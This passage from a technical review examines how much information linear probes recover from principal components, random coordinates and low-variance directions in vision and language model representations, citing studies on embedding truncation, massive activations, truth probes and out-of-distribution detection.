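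A classifier can also keep most of its accuracy after losing half its coordinates, even without redundancy. Suppose two classes differ a little in every coordinate, and the noise is independent, normally distributed and equal across coordinates. Removing half the coordinates divides the separation between the classes by √2. A probe with 98 per cent accuracy would fall to about 93 per cent, and one with 71 per cent accuracy to about 65 per cent. Both probes lose less than 10 per cent of their original score, so a loss that small is not by itself evidence of redundancy. E5-large lost only 2.3 per cent on classification, which suggests some redundancy, although the comparison is rough because many of the tasks have more than two classes.

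Takeshita and colleagues also removed half the dimensions of the final hidden state in two text-generating models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, along with the matching weights in the output layer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Llama kept about 85 per cent of its original score and Qwen about 99 per cent. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama fell from 76 per cent correct to about 1 per cent, and Qwen from 77 per cent to between 1 and 5 per cent.

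The difference probably comes from the number of decisions. A multiple-choice question requires one choice among four answers, while a written solution requires a choice from the whole vocabulary at every step. If each step of a 100-step solution had a 97 per cent chance of being right, all of them would be right only 5 per cent of the time.

The halved models' scores on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, don't measure the information left in the hidden state. Both models scored 50.07 per cent, which is at least 96 per cent of the original score. Exactly 50.07 per cent of the test's development questions have no answer, so a model that never answered would score the same.

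### Matryoshka training and PCA compression

If random coordinates do this well, training a model to put the important information in the first coordinates may gain little. *To MRL or not to MRL* (Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, 2026) compared encoders trained from five pretrained language models, each with and without the Matryoshka method. The two versions differed only in whether the loss also applied to the first 64, 128, 256, 512 and 768 coordinates. The ordinary versions did better in nearly every comparison until about 80 per cent of the coordinates were removed. Beyond that, the Matryoshka versions did better, by a growing margin.

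The 2026 paper always removes the last coordinates, although it calls its method random truncation. This is appropriate for the Matryoshka models, whose first coordinates are meant to be the best. For the ordinary models, it tests only one arbitrary subset, so it can't show how much results vary between subsets. The result agrees with the earlier one for a Matryoshka-trained ResNet50, where the first units had an advantage only when very few units remained. Matryoshka training also raised the variance of the first coordinates, which suggests that it concentrates information there.

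PCA is a stronger baseline for random coordinates to match, but its results depend on the data used to fit it. In the 2025 study, Takeshita and colleagues fitted PCA to 20,000 sentences from a general collection and kept half of the components. On classification, PCA beat random truncation for all six encoders. MPNet, for example, kept 99.6 per cent of its full score with PCA and 96.6 per cent with random truncation. On retrieval, PCA did worse for two of the six encoders, including Contriever, which kept 77.3 per cent of its score with PCA and 87.3 per cent with random coordinates. The sentences used to fit PCA may not have varied in the same ways as the retrieval texts, and centring the embeddings also changes their cosines.

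Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026), in *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, instead fitted the components to each task's own texts. They also stored each number with fewer bits, using one set of levels for all the coordinates. This works poorly for principal components because their variances are so unequal, and keeping more of them sometimes lowered the score. Kisako and colleagues therefore applied a random rotation after PCA, which spreads the variance over the coordinates without changing distances. The table shows results for gte-Qwen2 as percentages of the full embedding's score, with the first coordinates before the slash and the rotated components after it. Each entry is the score for the best combination of coordinates and bits within the storage limit.

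| Storage limit | Bits per text | Classification | Clustering | Retrieval | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 11 | 93.2 / 99.5 | 57.1 / 77.6 | 2.6 / 5.9 | 53.5 / 49.1 |
| 0.1% | 114 | 97.8 / 100.0 | 92.9 / 98.1 | 48.0 / 52.1 | 87.1 / 86.6 |
| 1% | 1,146 | 99.5 / 100.0 | 99.3 / 100.1 | 96.0 / 95.3 | 99.1 / 100.4 |
| 10% | 11,468 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 99.9 / 100.2 | 99.2 / 98.9 | 100.4 / 100.5 |

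Principal components help most when storage is most limited, particularly in clustering. Once storage reaches 1 per cent of the full embedding, the two methods are nearly equal, much like the ResNet50 curves above the point where they meet. At 1 per cent, the first coordinates of gte-Qwen2, which has no Matryoshka training, kept 96.0 per cent of the retrieval score. Those of Nomic, which has Matryoshka training, kept 66.0 per cent, but Nomic's full embedding is much smaller, so 1 per cent of it is only 245 bits.

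In Tsukagoshi and Sasano's earlier test of gte-Qwen2, classification on principal components levelled off almost two points below the full embedding. On the same datasets, Kisako and colleagues matched the full score with eight rotated components at eight bits each. Rotation adds no information, so the leading components can evidently hold the information needed for these tasks. The earlier gap therefore probably came from how the components or the probe were fitted, not from label information in the lower components.

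### Units against random directions

Random units in ResNet50 did much better than random projections with normally distributed weights. In a layer of d units, k random units and a random k-dimensional subspace both hold k/d of the variance on average, so the units' advantage cannot come from holding more variance. Both also preserve, on average, k/d of the squared distance between any two class averages.

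Even if single units represent meaningful features, random units won't necessarily do better on average than random directions. If one of 100 independent units of equal variance holds the target, twenty random units and twenty random directions both give an average R² of 0.2. The R² for directions varies less, with most draws between about 0.14 and 0.26. Units do better on average only if some other property of the layer is also aligned with them, as when a few units hold much of the noise.

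Scale could have an effect, depending on how Nanda and colleagues normalised the projection matrix. If they gave each column a length of 1, the new coordinates would vary about as much as an average unit. If they divided the whole matrix by its overall size, the coordinates' variance would be about k times smaller, and the probe would learn much more slowly.

Random normal weights also cause a problem because the columns of the matrix are not orthogonal. The projected coordinates would vary more in some directions than in others even if the layer varied equally in all directions. With k at 20 per cent of d, the variance would be about 7 times as large in the most variable direction as in the least variable. At 50 per cent the ratio would be about 34, and at 100 per cent the matrix would be close to singular. Gradient descent learns slowly along the low-variance directions.

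Comparing units with projections on the full layer is therefore a simple check on the probe's training. When k = d, a Gaussian random matrix is almost certainly invertible, so an ideal probe would do equally well on both, and any gap comes from how the probe was trained. An experimenter can avoid most of this problem by using a random rotation and solving for the probe directly. If random units still do better than random projections, the units are special in some way, because in a randomly oriented layer they would be no different from random directions.

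Fixed random directions can also be useful without a trained probe. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, chose 256 random directions in the 128-dimensional last layer of a network that estimates the orientation of surfaces. They measured how strongly the layer's projection onto each direction correlated with the finished network's error. The average squared correlation rose from 0.018 to 0.026 during training. If the layer varied equally in all directions, the average could not exceed 1/128, or about 0.008, so the error must be related to directions of above-average variance.

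### Partly privileged axes in language models

There is less reason to treat individual units as special in a language model's residual stream than in its feed-forward blocks. A feed-forward block applies a non-linear function to each unit separately, which gives the units a distinct role. No such function acts on the coordinates of the residual stream, so in principle they could be arbitrary.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested this on 12 models from six families. They ran 627 sentences through pairs of models. For each unit in one model, they found the most strongly correlated unit in the other and measured that correlation again on new sentences. Then they rotated one model's activations at random and repeated the matching. If the units were arbitrary, the rotation would make no difference.

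The average correlation was 0.27 for the original units and 0.25 after rotation. The gap was small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs. The original units also matched brain recordings better than rotated coordinates did, with correlations of 0.065 against 0.054 in one experiment and 0.071 against 0.052 in another. The same held on average for five kinds of linguistic feature, including grammar and word meaning. But a rotation chosen to maximise the match did better than the original units for every model and every target, usually by a wide margin. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the axes only partially canonical.

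In the residual stream, a probe on random units should do about as well as one on random directions, because a correlation of 0.27 corresponds to about 7 per cent of a unit's variance and 0.25 to about 6 per cent. The gap could be larger in ResNet50. De Varda and colleagues note that the original units in vision networks come much closer to the best possible rotation.

They also fitted ridge-penalised probes and found that the weights were more concentrated on a few units in the original coordinates than after a random rotation. A probe can put large weights on the clearest units even when many others would work, so this result does not mean that only those units carry the feature. Random subsets would be needed to show whether the heavily weighted units are indispensable. In the medical models, the units were feed-forward neurons. The non-linear function sets their axes apart from other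 directions, but a few hundred random neurons still did as well as the selected ones.

Most of the preference for the original axes develops during training. De Varda and colleagues compared copies of the Pythia language model trained from different random starting weights, using five model sizes. The gap between original and rotated units averaged 0.003 before training, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end. They suggest that Adam, the usual training algorithm, may be responsible, because it adjusts each weight's step size separately and so treats the original coordinates differently from rotated ones. Some residual coordinates may then receive most of their input from a few feed-forward neurons and take on similar responses.

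## Features that the leading components miss

In example C, the top components missed a signal present in every unit because 20 other factors were stronger. That layer was artificial, but ordinary training can also produce layers where this happens. A feature may have little variance even though the network computes it perfectly and depends on it for its output.

### An easy and a hard feature in one layer

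Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two features of a string of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value at one position, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other positions was odd. The remaining 27 positions were noise. Each network had four layers and a separate output for each feature, and learned to report both features perfectly, even for inputs outside its training set.

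Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the penultimate layer's variance each feature explained. They used a linear regression to predict the activations from the feature, the reverse of what a probe does. For a feature present in half of the inputs, the explained variance is a quarter of the squared distance between the layer's average activations with and without it. The easy feature explained far more variance than the hard one.

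The first two principal components separated the inputs into two clusters by the easy feature, with almost no trace of the hard one. When the team kept only those two components, the network was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. When they removed the leading components instead, accuracy on the hard feature held up better than accuracy on the easy one.

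A network can use two features equally despite such a difference in variance, because the output weights can compensate for it. Suppose the layer's average activations differ by 10 between the two values of the easy feature and by 1 between the two values of the hard feature. The features then have variances of 25 and 0.25. If the output weights for the hard feature are ten times as large, both features affect their outputs equally.

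To check that the network used both features, the team took the difference between the activations predicted with a feature present and with it absent, then added or subtracted multiples of this difference for every test input. Moving the activations along the easy feature's difference reversed all the easy answers and none of the hard ones. Moving them along the hard feature's difference reversed all the hard answers and none of the easy ones, except when the change was extremely large. The hard answers reversed with smaller changes than the easy ones, as we would expect if the output weights are larger along the hard feature's direction.

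Someone who probed this layer only for the hard feature would therefore see something like example C, with the easy feature as the nuisance factor. Training a network on additional easy features moved the hard feature further down the list of components.

### Why some features get more variance

Even before training, a linear probe can read the easy feature from the network's penultimate layer with at least 98 per cent accuracy. During training, the feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, particularly while accuracy on the hard feature was rising fastest.

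To separate the effect of learning order from that of difficulty, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature first. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. Part of the remaining gap came from the measure. A network can build the hard feature out of intermediate combinations of its four inputs, and the variance of those combinations does not count towards the feature. When the team also counted all the variance that any function of the four inputs could explain, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first but stayed large in networks that had learned both features together.

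The variance a feature explains also depends on how often it occurs. In another experiment, one easy and one hard feature were each present in half of the inputs, and a second feature of each kind was present in only a tenth. The network again learned them all, but the rare features explained less variance than common ones of the same difficulty. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features receive more training updates and so develop earlier. Some of the difference, however, follows directly from the p(1 − p)Δ² formula given earlier for classes. If the distance Δ is the same, a feature present in a tenth of the inputs has only 36 per cent of the variance of one present in half.

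In transformers trained to report several features one after another, features reported earlier and features with more possible values generally explained more variance near the output. In a network trained on artificial English sentences, a noun's identity explained much more variance than whether it was singular or plural. A feature with only two values may therefore rank low among the components because the same layer must also distinguish dozens of words.

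How hard features are to learn does not always predict which has more variance. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object. Colour was the easiest to learn and shape took the longest. Colour had the most variance in convolutional networks without residual connections, but shape had the most in ResNets. When each image had three objects and each property had only two classes, colour and texture had more variance than shape in the ResNets too. We therefore can't tell from a label's difficulty whether the leading components of a network like ResNet50 will miss it.

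The other exception occurred in the small networks with binary inputs, where moderate dropout combined with Adam gave the hard feature slightly more variance by the end of training. Dropout with plain gradient descent did not have this effect. Even with Adam, the easy feature dominated earlier in training, when the network had already learned the hard one well.

These differences in variance can make a probe's results misleading even when the probe uses the whole layer. Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers on the frozen activations to predict a new label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one. A probe direction may therefore mostly reflect a high-variance feature that happens to correlate with the label.

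Leading components can also look sufficient because the test is too easy. Lampinen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a transformer restricted to the top components of its attention inputs was accurate on familiar data but failed on harder test sets. They suggest that the harder cases depend on complex features that account for less variance. This explanation is unproven for that transformer, but it is a good reason to plot the top-k curve separately for difficult examples.

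### A few huge activations in language models

In many language models, a single principal component accounts for nearly all the variance but contains little information about the text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this to massive activations, extremely large values in a few units at a few token positions, often the first token of a text. Early feed-forward layers produce these values, which help create attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention in later layers regardless of their meaning.

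A small group of tokens can dominate PCA if it lies far enough from the others. Suppose 1 per cent of tokens lie at a distance of 100 from the rest, and all other differences between tokens have a total variance of 5. The distance between the groups contributes 0.01 × 0.99 × 100², or 99, to the variance. The first component then explains about 95 per cent of the variance, although it does little more than identify the unusual tokens.

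Delisle and Tan measured the first component's share throughout Pythia-160M, a model with 768 units per layer, and in three untrained copies.

| Position in the model | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 5.0% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.2–4.9% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 3.9–5.0% |
| Layer 4 | 93.3% | 3.8–4.6% |
| Layer 8 | 87.3% | 4.1–4.5% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 4.0–4.5% |
| Layer 11, the last | 64.0% | 4.1–4.4% |
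| After final normalisation | 6.0% | 3.9–4.1% |

The untrained copies show that the architecture alone does not produce the effect. The last row shows how much the effect depends on the size of the activation vectors. Normalisation brings every token's vector to a similar size, so the unusual tokens no longer lie far from the rest. Transformer layers of this kind also normalise the residual stream before using it, so PCA on normalised vectors is closer to what the next layer uses than PCA on the raw residual stream.

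Image models can have the same problem. In DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, the first component held 96.2 per cent of the variance across image patches. Adding register tokens, which can hold these large values instead, reduced the share to about 4 per cent.

### What happens to "keep 95 per cent of the variance"

A common way to choose k is to keep enough components to explain 95 per cent of the variance. Delisle and Tan list variance shares for nine language models, and in the middle layers of five of them, that rule keeps only one component.

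They also trained probes on four text-classification tasks covering sentiment, news topics and emotions. The inputs were activations averaged over up to 64 tokens. Guessing would score about 35 per cent on average if the classes were equally common. The last column of the table gives the share of the variance outside the first component that the next 64 components fail to explain.

| Model | First component's share of variance | Accuracy, whole layer | Accuracy without first component | Accuracy, first component only | Other variance missed by the next 64 |
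|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 38.2% | 54% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 79.2% | 79.2% | 38.6% | 44% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 38.7% | 66% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 39.7% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 86.4% | 86.4% | 38.4% | 69% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 86.2% | 86.3% | 38.7% | 59% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 39.7% | 52% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 86.4% | 86.6% | 39.8% | 52% |

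In GPT-2, the 95 per cent rule would therefore reduce the probe's accuracy from 80 per cent to 38 per cent, while discarding the one component it keeps would not reduce accuracy at all. Raising the threshold to 99 per cent would not help with Qwen-2.5-7B, where the first component explains more than 99 per cent of the variance. In Gemma-2-9B, the first 65 components explain only about 84 per cent of the variance, so the 95 per cent rule would keep more than 65. The number of components that the rule keeps reflects the size of the massive activations more than how compressed the rest of the layer is.

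Other summaries based on variance fail in the same way. If one component has 93 per cent of the variance, the participation ratio cannot exceed 1/0.93², or about 1.16, whatever the other directions contain. Reconstruction scores can also be misleadingly high. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of learned directions. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

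A comparison at fixed k suffers much less. If the first component contains nothing about the label, the top 64 components are only as useful to an unpenalised probe as components 2 to 64 alone, so the loss is large at k = 1 but negligible at k = 64. The plot of recoverable variance is harder to interpret, because massive activations occupy only a few units and most small random subsets contain none of them. Those subsets may recover far less variance than the top components without losing any information about the text. Plotting the recoverable variance again without the first component would show whether this has happened.

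Experimenters can also leave out the first token when fitting PCA. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the first component's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7 per cent because massive activations also occur at other positions. Normalising each token's vector works in both cases, but dividing each unit by its standard deviation does not bring the unusual tokens closer to the rest in the affected units.

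GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B both depend on the first component. When Delisle and Tan replaced its coordinate with its overall average, GPT-2's loss in predicting the next token rose from 3.93 to 4.73, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 2.60 to 4.61. Replacing the coordinate with the average for the token's position in the text left both losses almost unchanged, so the value the models need at each position is nearly the same for every text. A direction can therefore have high variance and matter to the model, yet be of no use to a probe for the text's topic or sentiment.

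### How much variance truth takes up

Researchers often look for a truth direction in language models, along which true statements differ from false ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes on nine kinds of statement and measured how much of the variance lay along each probe's direction. The table gives their results for layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 4,096 units. They used the activation at each statement's final token, so massive activations at the first token did not affect the results.

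| Statements to judge | Variance along the truth probe | Largest variance at right angles to it |
|---|---|---|
| One fact about a city | 17.01% | 29.25% |
| One negated fact | 13.62% | 8.51% |
| Two facts joined by "and" | 29.30% | 18.46% |
| Count over two cities | 3.28% | 11.63% |
| Count over five cities | 1.12% | 42.63% |
| Two counts over six cities | 1.06% | 34.75% |
| Arithmetic, one operation | 1.01% | 32.56% |
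| Arithmetic, two operations | 0.67% | 35.95% |
| Arithmetic, three operations | 0.49% | 28.17% |

Truth is one of the main differences between simple factual statements. For one-step arithmetic, it accounts for about 1 per cent of the variance, yet a probe still separates correct sums from incorrect ones well. A probe for counts over five cities does worse, with an AUROC of about 0.82, although its direction accounts for slightly more of the variance. The share of variance is therefore a poor guide to how well a probe can separate true statements from false ones.

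Several of the low-share tasks are also hard for the probe to read, particularly arithmetic with two or three operations. Low variance is not necessarily the reason, because the model may not have computed the answer by that layer, which would leave little difference between true and false statements for the probe to detect.

Even the smallest share of the variance is large compared with the 0.02 per cent that a random direction in the layer would have on average. If a principal component has a share s of the variance, at most 1/s components can have a share that large. A component with 1.01 per cent must therefore be among the first 99, and one with 0.49 per cent among the first 204. If the truth directions were principal components, a top-k probe with a few hundred components would include all of them.

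However, a probe direction is usually a mixture of components. If 3 per cent of its squared weight fell on a component with a third of the variance, and the rest on components with almost none, its share of the variance would also be about 1 per cent. The information about truth could lie entirely in the low-variance part. Poulis and colleagues also trained their probes with weight decay of 0.1, which favours high-variance directions and may have raised the shares. The shares would be smaller on general text, as with other narrow tasks. Only a top-k curve can show how many components a probe needs.

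### Where the leading components are enough

The best evidence for relying on leading components comes from the top-k curves in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*. A probe on Qwen3-1.7B needed roughly 64 to 128 of a layer's 2,048 components, or 3 to 6 per cent, to recover an ideal observer's probabilities for the hidden states of a random process. Probes on the middle layers needed more components than those on the early or late layers.

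Even 64 components is far more than the target requires. The processes had four hidden states whose probabilities add up to one, so three numbers fully describe the observer's estimate. The best linear prediction of those numbers needs only three directions, chosen using the targets. PCA needed about 20 to 40 times as many components to cover those directions, so the estimate is not confined to the first few.

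The setting also favours PCA. The inputs were long sequences from one process at a time, written in a small set of symbols. They differed mainly in which symbols had appeared and in what order, which is also what determines the probabilities. Components fitted on ordinary text might perform much worse with the same k.

The paper also recommends top components as a way to restrict the probe to features that the model uses, but its own intervention results only partly support this. The researchers ran the model on one sequence and replaced the top eight components of its activation with those from a second sequence. In many layers, this moved the model's prediction towards the one that suited the second sequence. But in the first three layers, for a process with noisy observations, it had no such effect, although a probe on the same eight components performed well. Replacing the entire activation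 in those layers also failed. Conversely, the network in Lampinen and colleagues' study used the hard feature even though the first two components missed it.

### An argument from variance about rhetorical questions

In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) used the size of the components to justify discarding most of them. They probed language models, mainly Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, for whether a question was rhetorical or a real request for information. They used 4,997 questions from Twitter and 971 from Reddit as separate datasets, and kept 64 principal components for each dataset and layer.

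The comparison used three probes. The difference-of-means probe subtracts the average activation for informational questions from the average for rhetorical ones, and scores each new question by projecting its activation onto the resulting direction. The other two, a logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, learn their weights by training.

When Yao and colleagues gave the difference-of-means probe 64 components instead of the full layer, its AUROC changed by less than one percentage point. The 64th component explained well below 1 per cent of the variance, and each later one must explain even less. They concluded that the later components were unlikely to help the trained probes either, and might add noise.

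A difference-of-means probe gives little weight to low-variance components, even when they are highly informative. Its weight on each component is the difference between the two class averages along that component. If the classes are equally common, this difference cannot exceed twice the component's standard deviation. A trained probe has no such limit and can put a large weight on a small but reliable difference.

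Suppose two classes differ along two independent components, with normally distributed noise. On the first, the class averages are 10 apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. On the second, the averages are 0.4 apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The second component has only 0.04 per cent of the combined variance but separates the classes four times as well.

| Probe | AUROC with both components | AUROC with the first only |
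|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Best linear probe | 0.998 | 0.76 |

Removing the second component has no visible effect on the first probe but ruins the second probe. Yao and colleagues' test would have shown no loss here.

Their results suggest that trained probes and difference-of-means probes use the activations differently. On the Twitter questions, the trained probes reached AUROCs of about 0.85 to 0.9, compared with about 0.8 for the difference of means, and the cosine between their directions and the difference-of-means direction was mostly below 0.7. The result for one probe is therefore a poor guide to the results for others. The gap in AUROC arose within the first 64 components, so it isn't evidence that later components contain anything useful.

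Together, the components after the 64th can also hold much of the variance, even if the 64th itself holds little. The Reddit training set had 384 examples, so PCA fitted on it can find at most 383 components. If the 64th held 0.2 per cent of the variance, the 319 after it could together hold up to 64 per cent. The remainder was large in Delisle and Tan's measurements of Llama-3.1-8B, where the 64 components after the first did not explain 69 per cent of the variance outside the first. However, those measurements used every token of encyclopedia text instead of the last token of each question.

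Keeping 64 components may still have been sensible. With thousands of units and only 384 training examples, a probe on the full layer could easily overfit, and truncation is one way to limit this. The problem is treating the result as evidence that the discarded components contain nothing useful.

The truncation could also affect the paper's main conclusion, that models represent rhetorical questions along several different directions. Probes trained on the two datasets had cosine similarities of only about 0.2 to 0.4. But each probe could use only the 64 leading components of its own dataset, and those components differed between datasets. If both datasets shared a low-variance direction for rhetorical questions, neither probe could have put much weight on it, and the probes' cosine similarity would understate how much the datasets have in common.

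The Twitter dataset, with 3,200 training questions, is large enough to test this with logistic probes on 64, 128, 256 and more components, tuning the ridge penalty separately for each size. If accuracy stayed level and the cosines between datasets remained low, the choice of 64 would be sound for this task. A probe on the components after the 64th would test more directly whether they contain any information about the label.

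## What a probe on low-variance components does and does not show

A probe measures only how well a linear map predicts one label on one set of inputs. It can therefore fail on the low-variance components even if they contain more than noise, and succeed even if the network keeps no useful information there.

### Deleting the lowest-variance directions of CLIP

CLIP learns to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. In *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026) averaged the covariance matrices of the image and text embeddings and looked for a sharp drop in the eigenvalues. They treated every direction with less than about 0.025 per cent of the total variance as noise. In CLIP ViT-L/14, this applied to 164 of the 768 directions.

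They removed these directions and had the model classify ImageNet pictures zero-shot, by choosing the class whose written name has the embedding most similar to the picture's. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, 500 times for each model. The table gives the percentage of pictures whose correct class was among the top five. SigLIP and SigLIP2 are later models of the same kind.

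| Model | Directions removed | Full embedding | Without the lowest-variance directions | Without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 14 of 512 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 21 of 512 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 87.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 164 of 768 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.3 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 118 of 768 | 92.7 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| SigLIP2 ViT-B/16 | 185 of 768 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 85.2 |
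| SigLIP2 ViT-L/16 | 405 of 1,024 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 83.9 |

In every model, removing the lowest-variance directions did less harm than removing random directions, but this control removed far more variance. In CLIP ViT-L/14, the 164 lowest-variance directions hold at most 4 per cent of the variance, while 164 random ones hold 21 per cent on average. In SigLIP2 ViT-L/16, the shares are at most 10 per cent and about 40 per cent. A control with matched variance would remove only about 30 random directions from CLIP ViT-L/14, which might also do very little harm.

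Zero-shot classification is also a weaker test than a trained probe. The text embeddings fix the weights, so a direction along which the pictures hardly vary can have little effect on the scores, however well it separates two classes. A trained probe could give that direction a large weight. The results justify deleting these directions before zero-shot classification, but they don't show whether a trained probe would lose accuracy without them.

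In CLIP ViT-L/14, the pictures with the largest projections onto the deleted directions were mostly placeholders for unavailable images. When Grzywaczewski and colleagues estimated the image covariance from ImageNet alone, scenes from Marvel films appeared instead, perhaps because the films are newer than ImageNet. Such a direction can have low variance because few inputs have large projections onto it. By the p(1 − p)Δ² formula, if one picture in 10,000 is a placeholder, and the placeholders lie as far from the rest as the square root of the total variance, the difference adds only 0.01 per cent to the variance. That is below the cut-off for noise, yet a probe could still detect placeholders almost perfectly.

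Removing the directions also slightly raised the average cosine similarity between pictures and their own captions, by about 0.001 in CLIP ViT-L/14 and 0.01 in SigLIP2 ViT-L/16. If a picture and its caption are unrelated along some directions, deleting those directions shortens both vectors and so raises a positive cosine. The same could happen with the wrong caption, so the increase does not necessarily mean better matching.

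### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Trailing components can help to recognise inputs unlike the training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tried both classification and detection on the 512-unit final layer of a residual network trained on CIFAR10. A logistic regression on all the components classified 94.1 per cent of the pictures correctly, as did one on the first nine. A regression on components 10 to 512 classified only 20.5 per cent correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

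They then tested whether the same layer could distinguish CIFAR10 pictures from photographs of house numbers. They used the squared Mahalanobis distance, Σ yᵢ²/λᵢ, where yᵢ is a picture's coordinate along component i, measured from the training average, and λᵢ is the variance of that component. Because of the division by variance, a shift of 0.05 along a component with a standard deviation of 0.01 counts as much as a shift of 50 along one with a standard deviation of 10.

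This distance had an AUROC of 0.94 on components 10 to 512 alone, the same as on the whole layer. A version that first subtracted the nearest class average reached only 0.88 on the leading nine components alone.

The CIFAR10 classes hardly differ from one another along the trailing components, but images of house numbers differ from all of them. A bottom-k probe trained on CIFAR10 labels cannot learn this difference because its training set contains no house numbers. Its failure means only that the components carry little information about those ten classes.

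*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) combines trailing components with the network's class scores. It measures the length of the part of each activation vector outside the leading components, multiplies it by a constant to match the scale of the class scores, and subtracts the logarithm of the summed exponentials of those scores. A higher result means a less familiar picture. The table gives AUROCs for BiT, a residual network trained on ImageNet, with 1,000 leading components. These differ slightly from ordinary principal components because *ViM* measures activations from an origin that cancels the output layer's biases, rather than from the average activation.

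| Unfamiliar pictures | Average length outside the leading components | Trailing components only | Class scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 8.16 | 0.977 | 0.811 | 0.989 |
| ImageNet-O, chosen to fool detectors | 5.16 | 0.816 | 0.636 | 0.839 |
| OpenImage-O, varied photographs | 5.04 | 0.806 | 0.848 | 0.915 |
| iNaturalist, plant species | 4.65 | 0.768 | 0.845 | 0.893 |

Trailing components work best for textures, which extend furthest outside the leading components, and worst for the iNaturalist plants, which extend the least. Combining the two sources of information works better than either one alone on all four sets, so they complement each other.

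Later work has weighted the low-variance directions more carefully. In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) trained an autoencoder to reconstruct the activations of medical images and examined its errors. Dividing the errors by their usual variance in each direction raised the average AUROC from 0.816 to 0.860, only 0.010 above the score of a plain PCA residual. In a test on cell images, errors were larger on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, and the ratio between them was 1.64 times as high in the low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones.

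Dividing by the variance can also hide a change along the leading components. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 detection methods on artefacts such as ink marks in photographs of skin lesions. Most methods detected red ink, which resembles a lesion, better than ink of other colours. On dissimilar colours, methods based on hidden layers lost an average of 7.1 AUROC points, and methods based on the network's confidence lost 1.5. Components with more variance tended to be more sensitive to the artefact's colour (a rank correlation of 0.47), so a method that gives those components little weight can miss a large change of colour. With ordinary distances, the leading components dominate and can hide changes along the others. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) gives this as the reason nearest-neighbour detection misses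 small disturbances such as sensor noise.

### How noise attracts large weights

A bottom-k probe can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the network. Suppose a component with standard deviation σ_v is unrelated to a target with standard deviation σ_f. In a sample of n inputs, their covariance will typically be about σ_vσ_f/√n instead of exactly zero. An unpenalised probe divides this covariance by the component's variance, σ_v². As Emneby and colleagues show, the resulting weight is of the order

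σ_f / (σ_v √n)

With 8,000 examples and σ_f = 1, a useless component gets a weight of about 0.01 if its standard deviation is 1, and about 1.1 if its standard deviation is 0.01. Low-variance noise can therefore almost entirely determine the direction of the probe's weight vector.

Low variance has no such effect on accuracy. Multiplying a useless component's weight by σ_v gives its typical contribution to the predictions, σ_f/√n, which does not depend on the component's variance. Together, k useless components appear to explain about k/n of the target's variance in the training sample, or 12.5 per cent for 1,000 components and 8,000 examples. This apparent fit disappears on held-out examples because the chance covariances do not recur.

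### Decodable directions that change nothing

Researchers can test whether a network uses the direction a probe has found by changing the activation along that direction and checking whether the output changes as it should. Emneby and colleagues did this in two networks, comparing unpenalised and ridge-penalised probes with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction for its effect on the output rather than for decoding accuracy.

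The smaller network was a four-layer transformer with 64 units per layer, trained to predict symbols from a random process with three hidden states. The researchers tested whether the probes could recover the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states. Each set of state probabilities has known correct next-symbol probabilities, so the researchers could also shift the activation towards a chosen set and measure the error in the network's output.

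The larger network was Llama-2-7B, and the target was a person's year of birth. The probes read layer 8 at the last token of the name. The researchers ran the model on two people's names and replaced the first person's coordinate along the direction with the second person's. If the model uses that direction, the decade of birth it predicts for the first person should move to the second person's.

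Both losses in the table are mean squared errors. The last column gives the angle to the direction found by distributed alignment search, or to the plane it found in the transformer.

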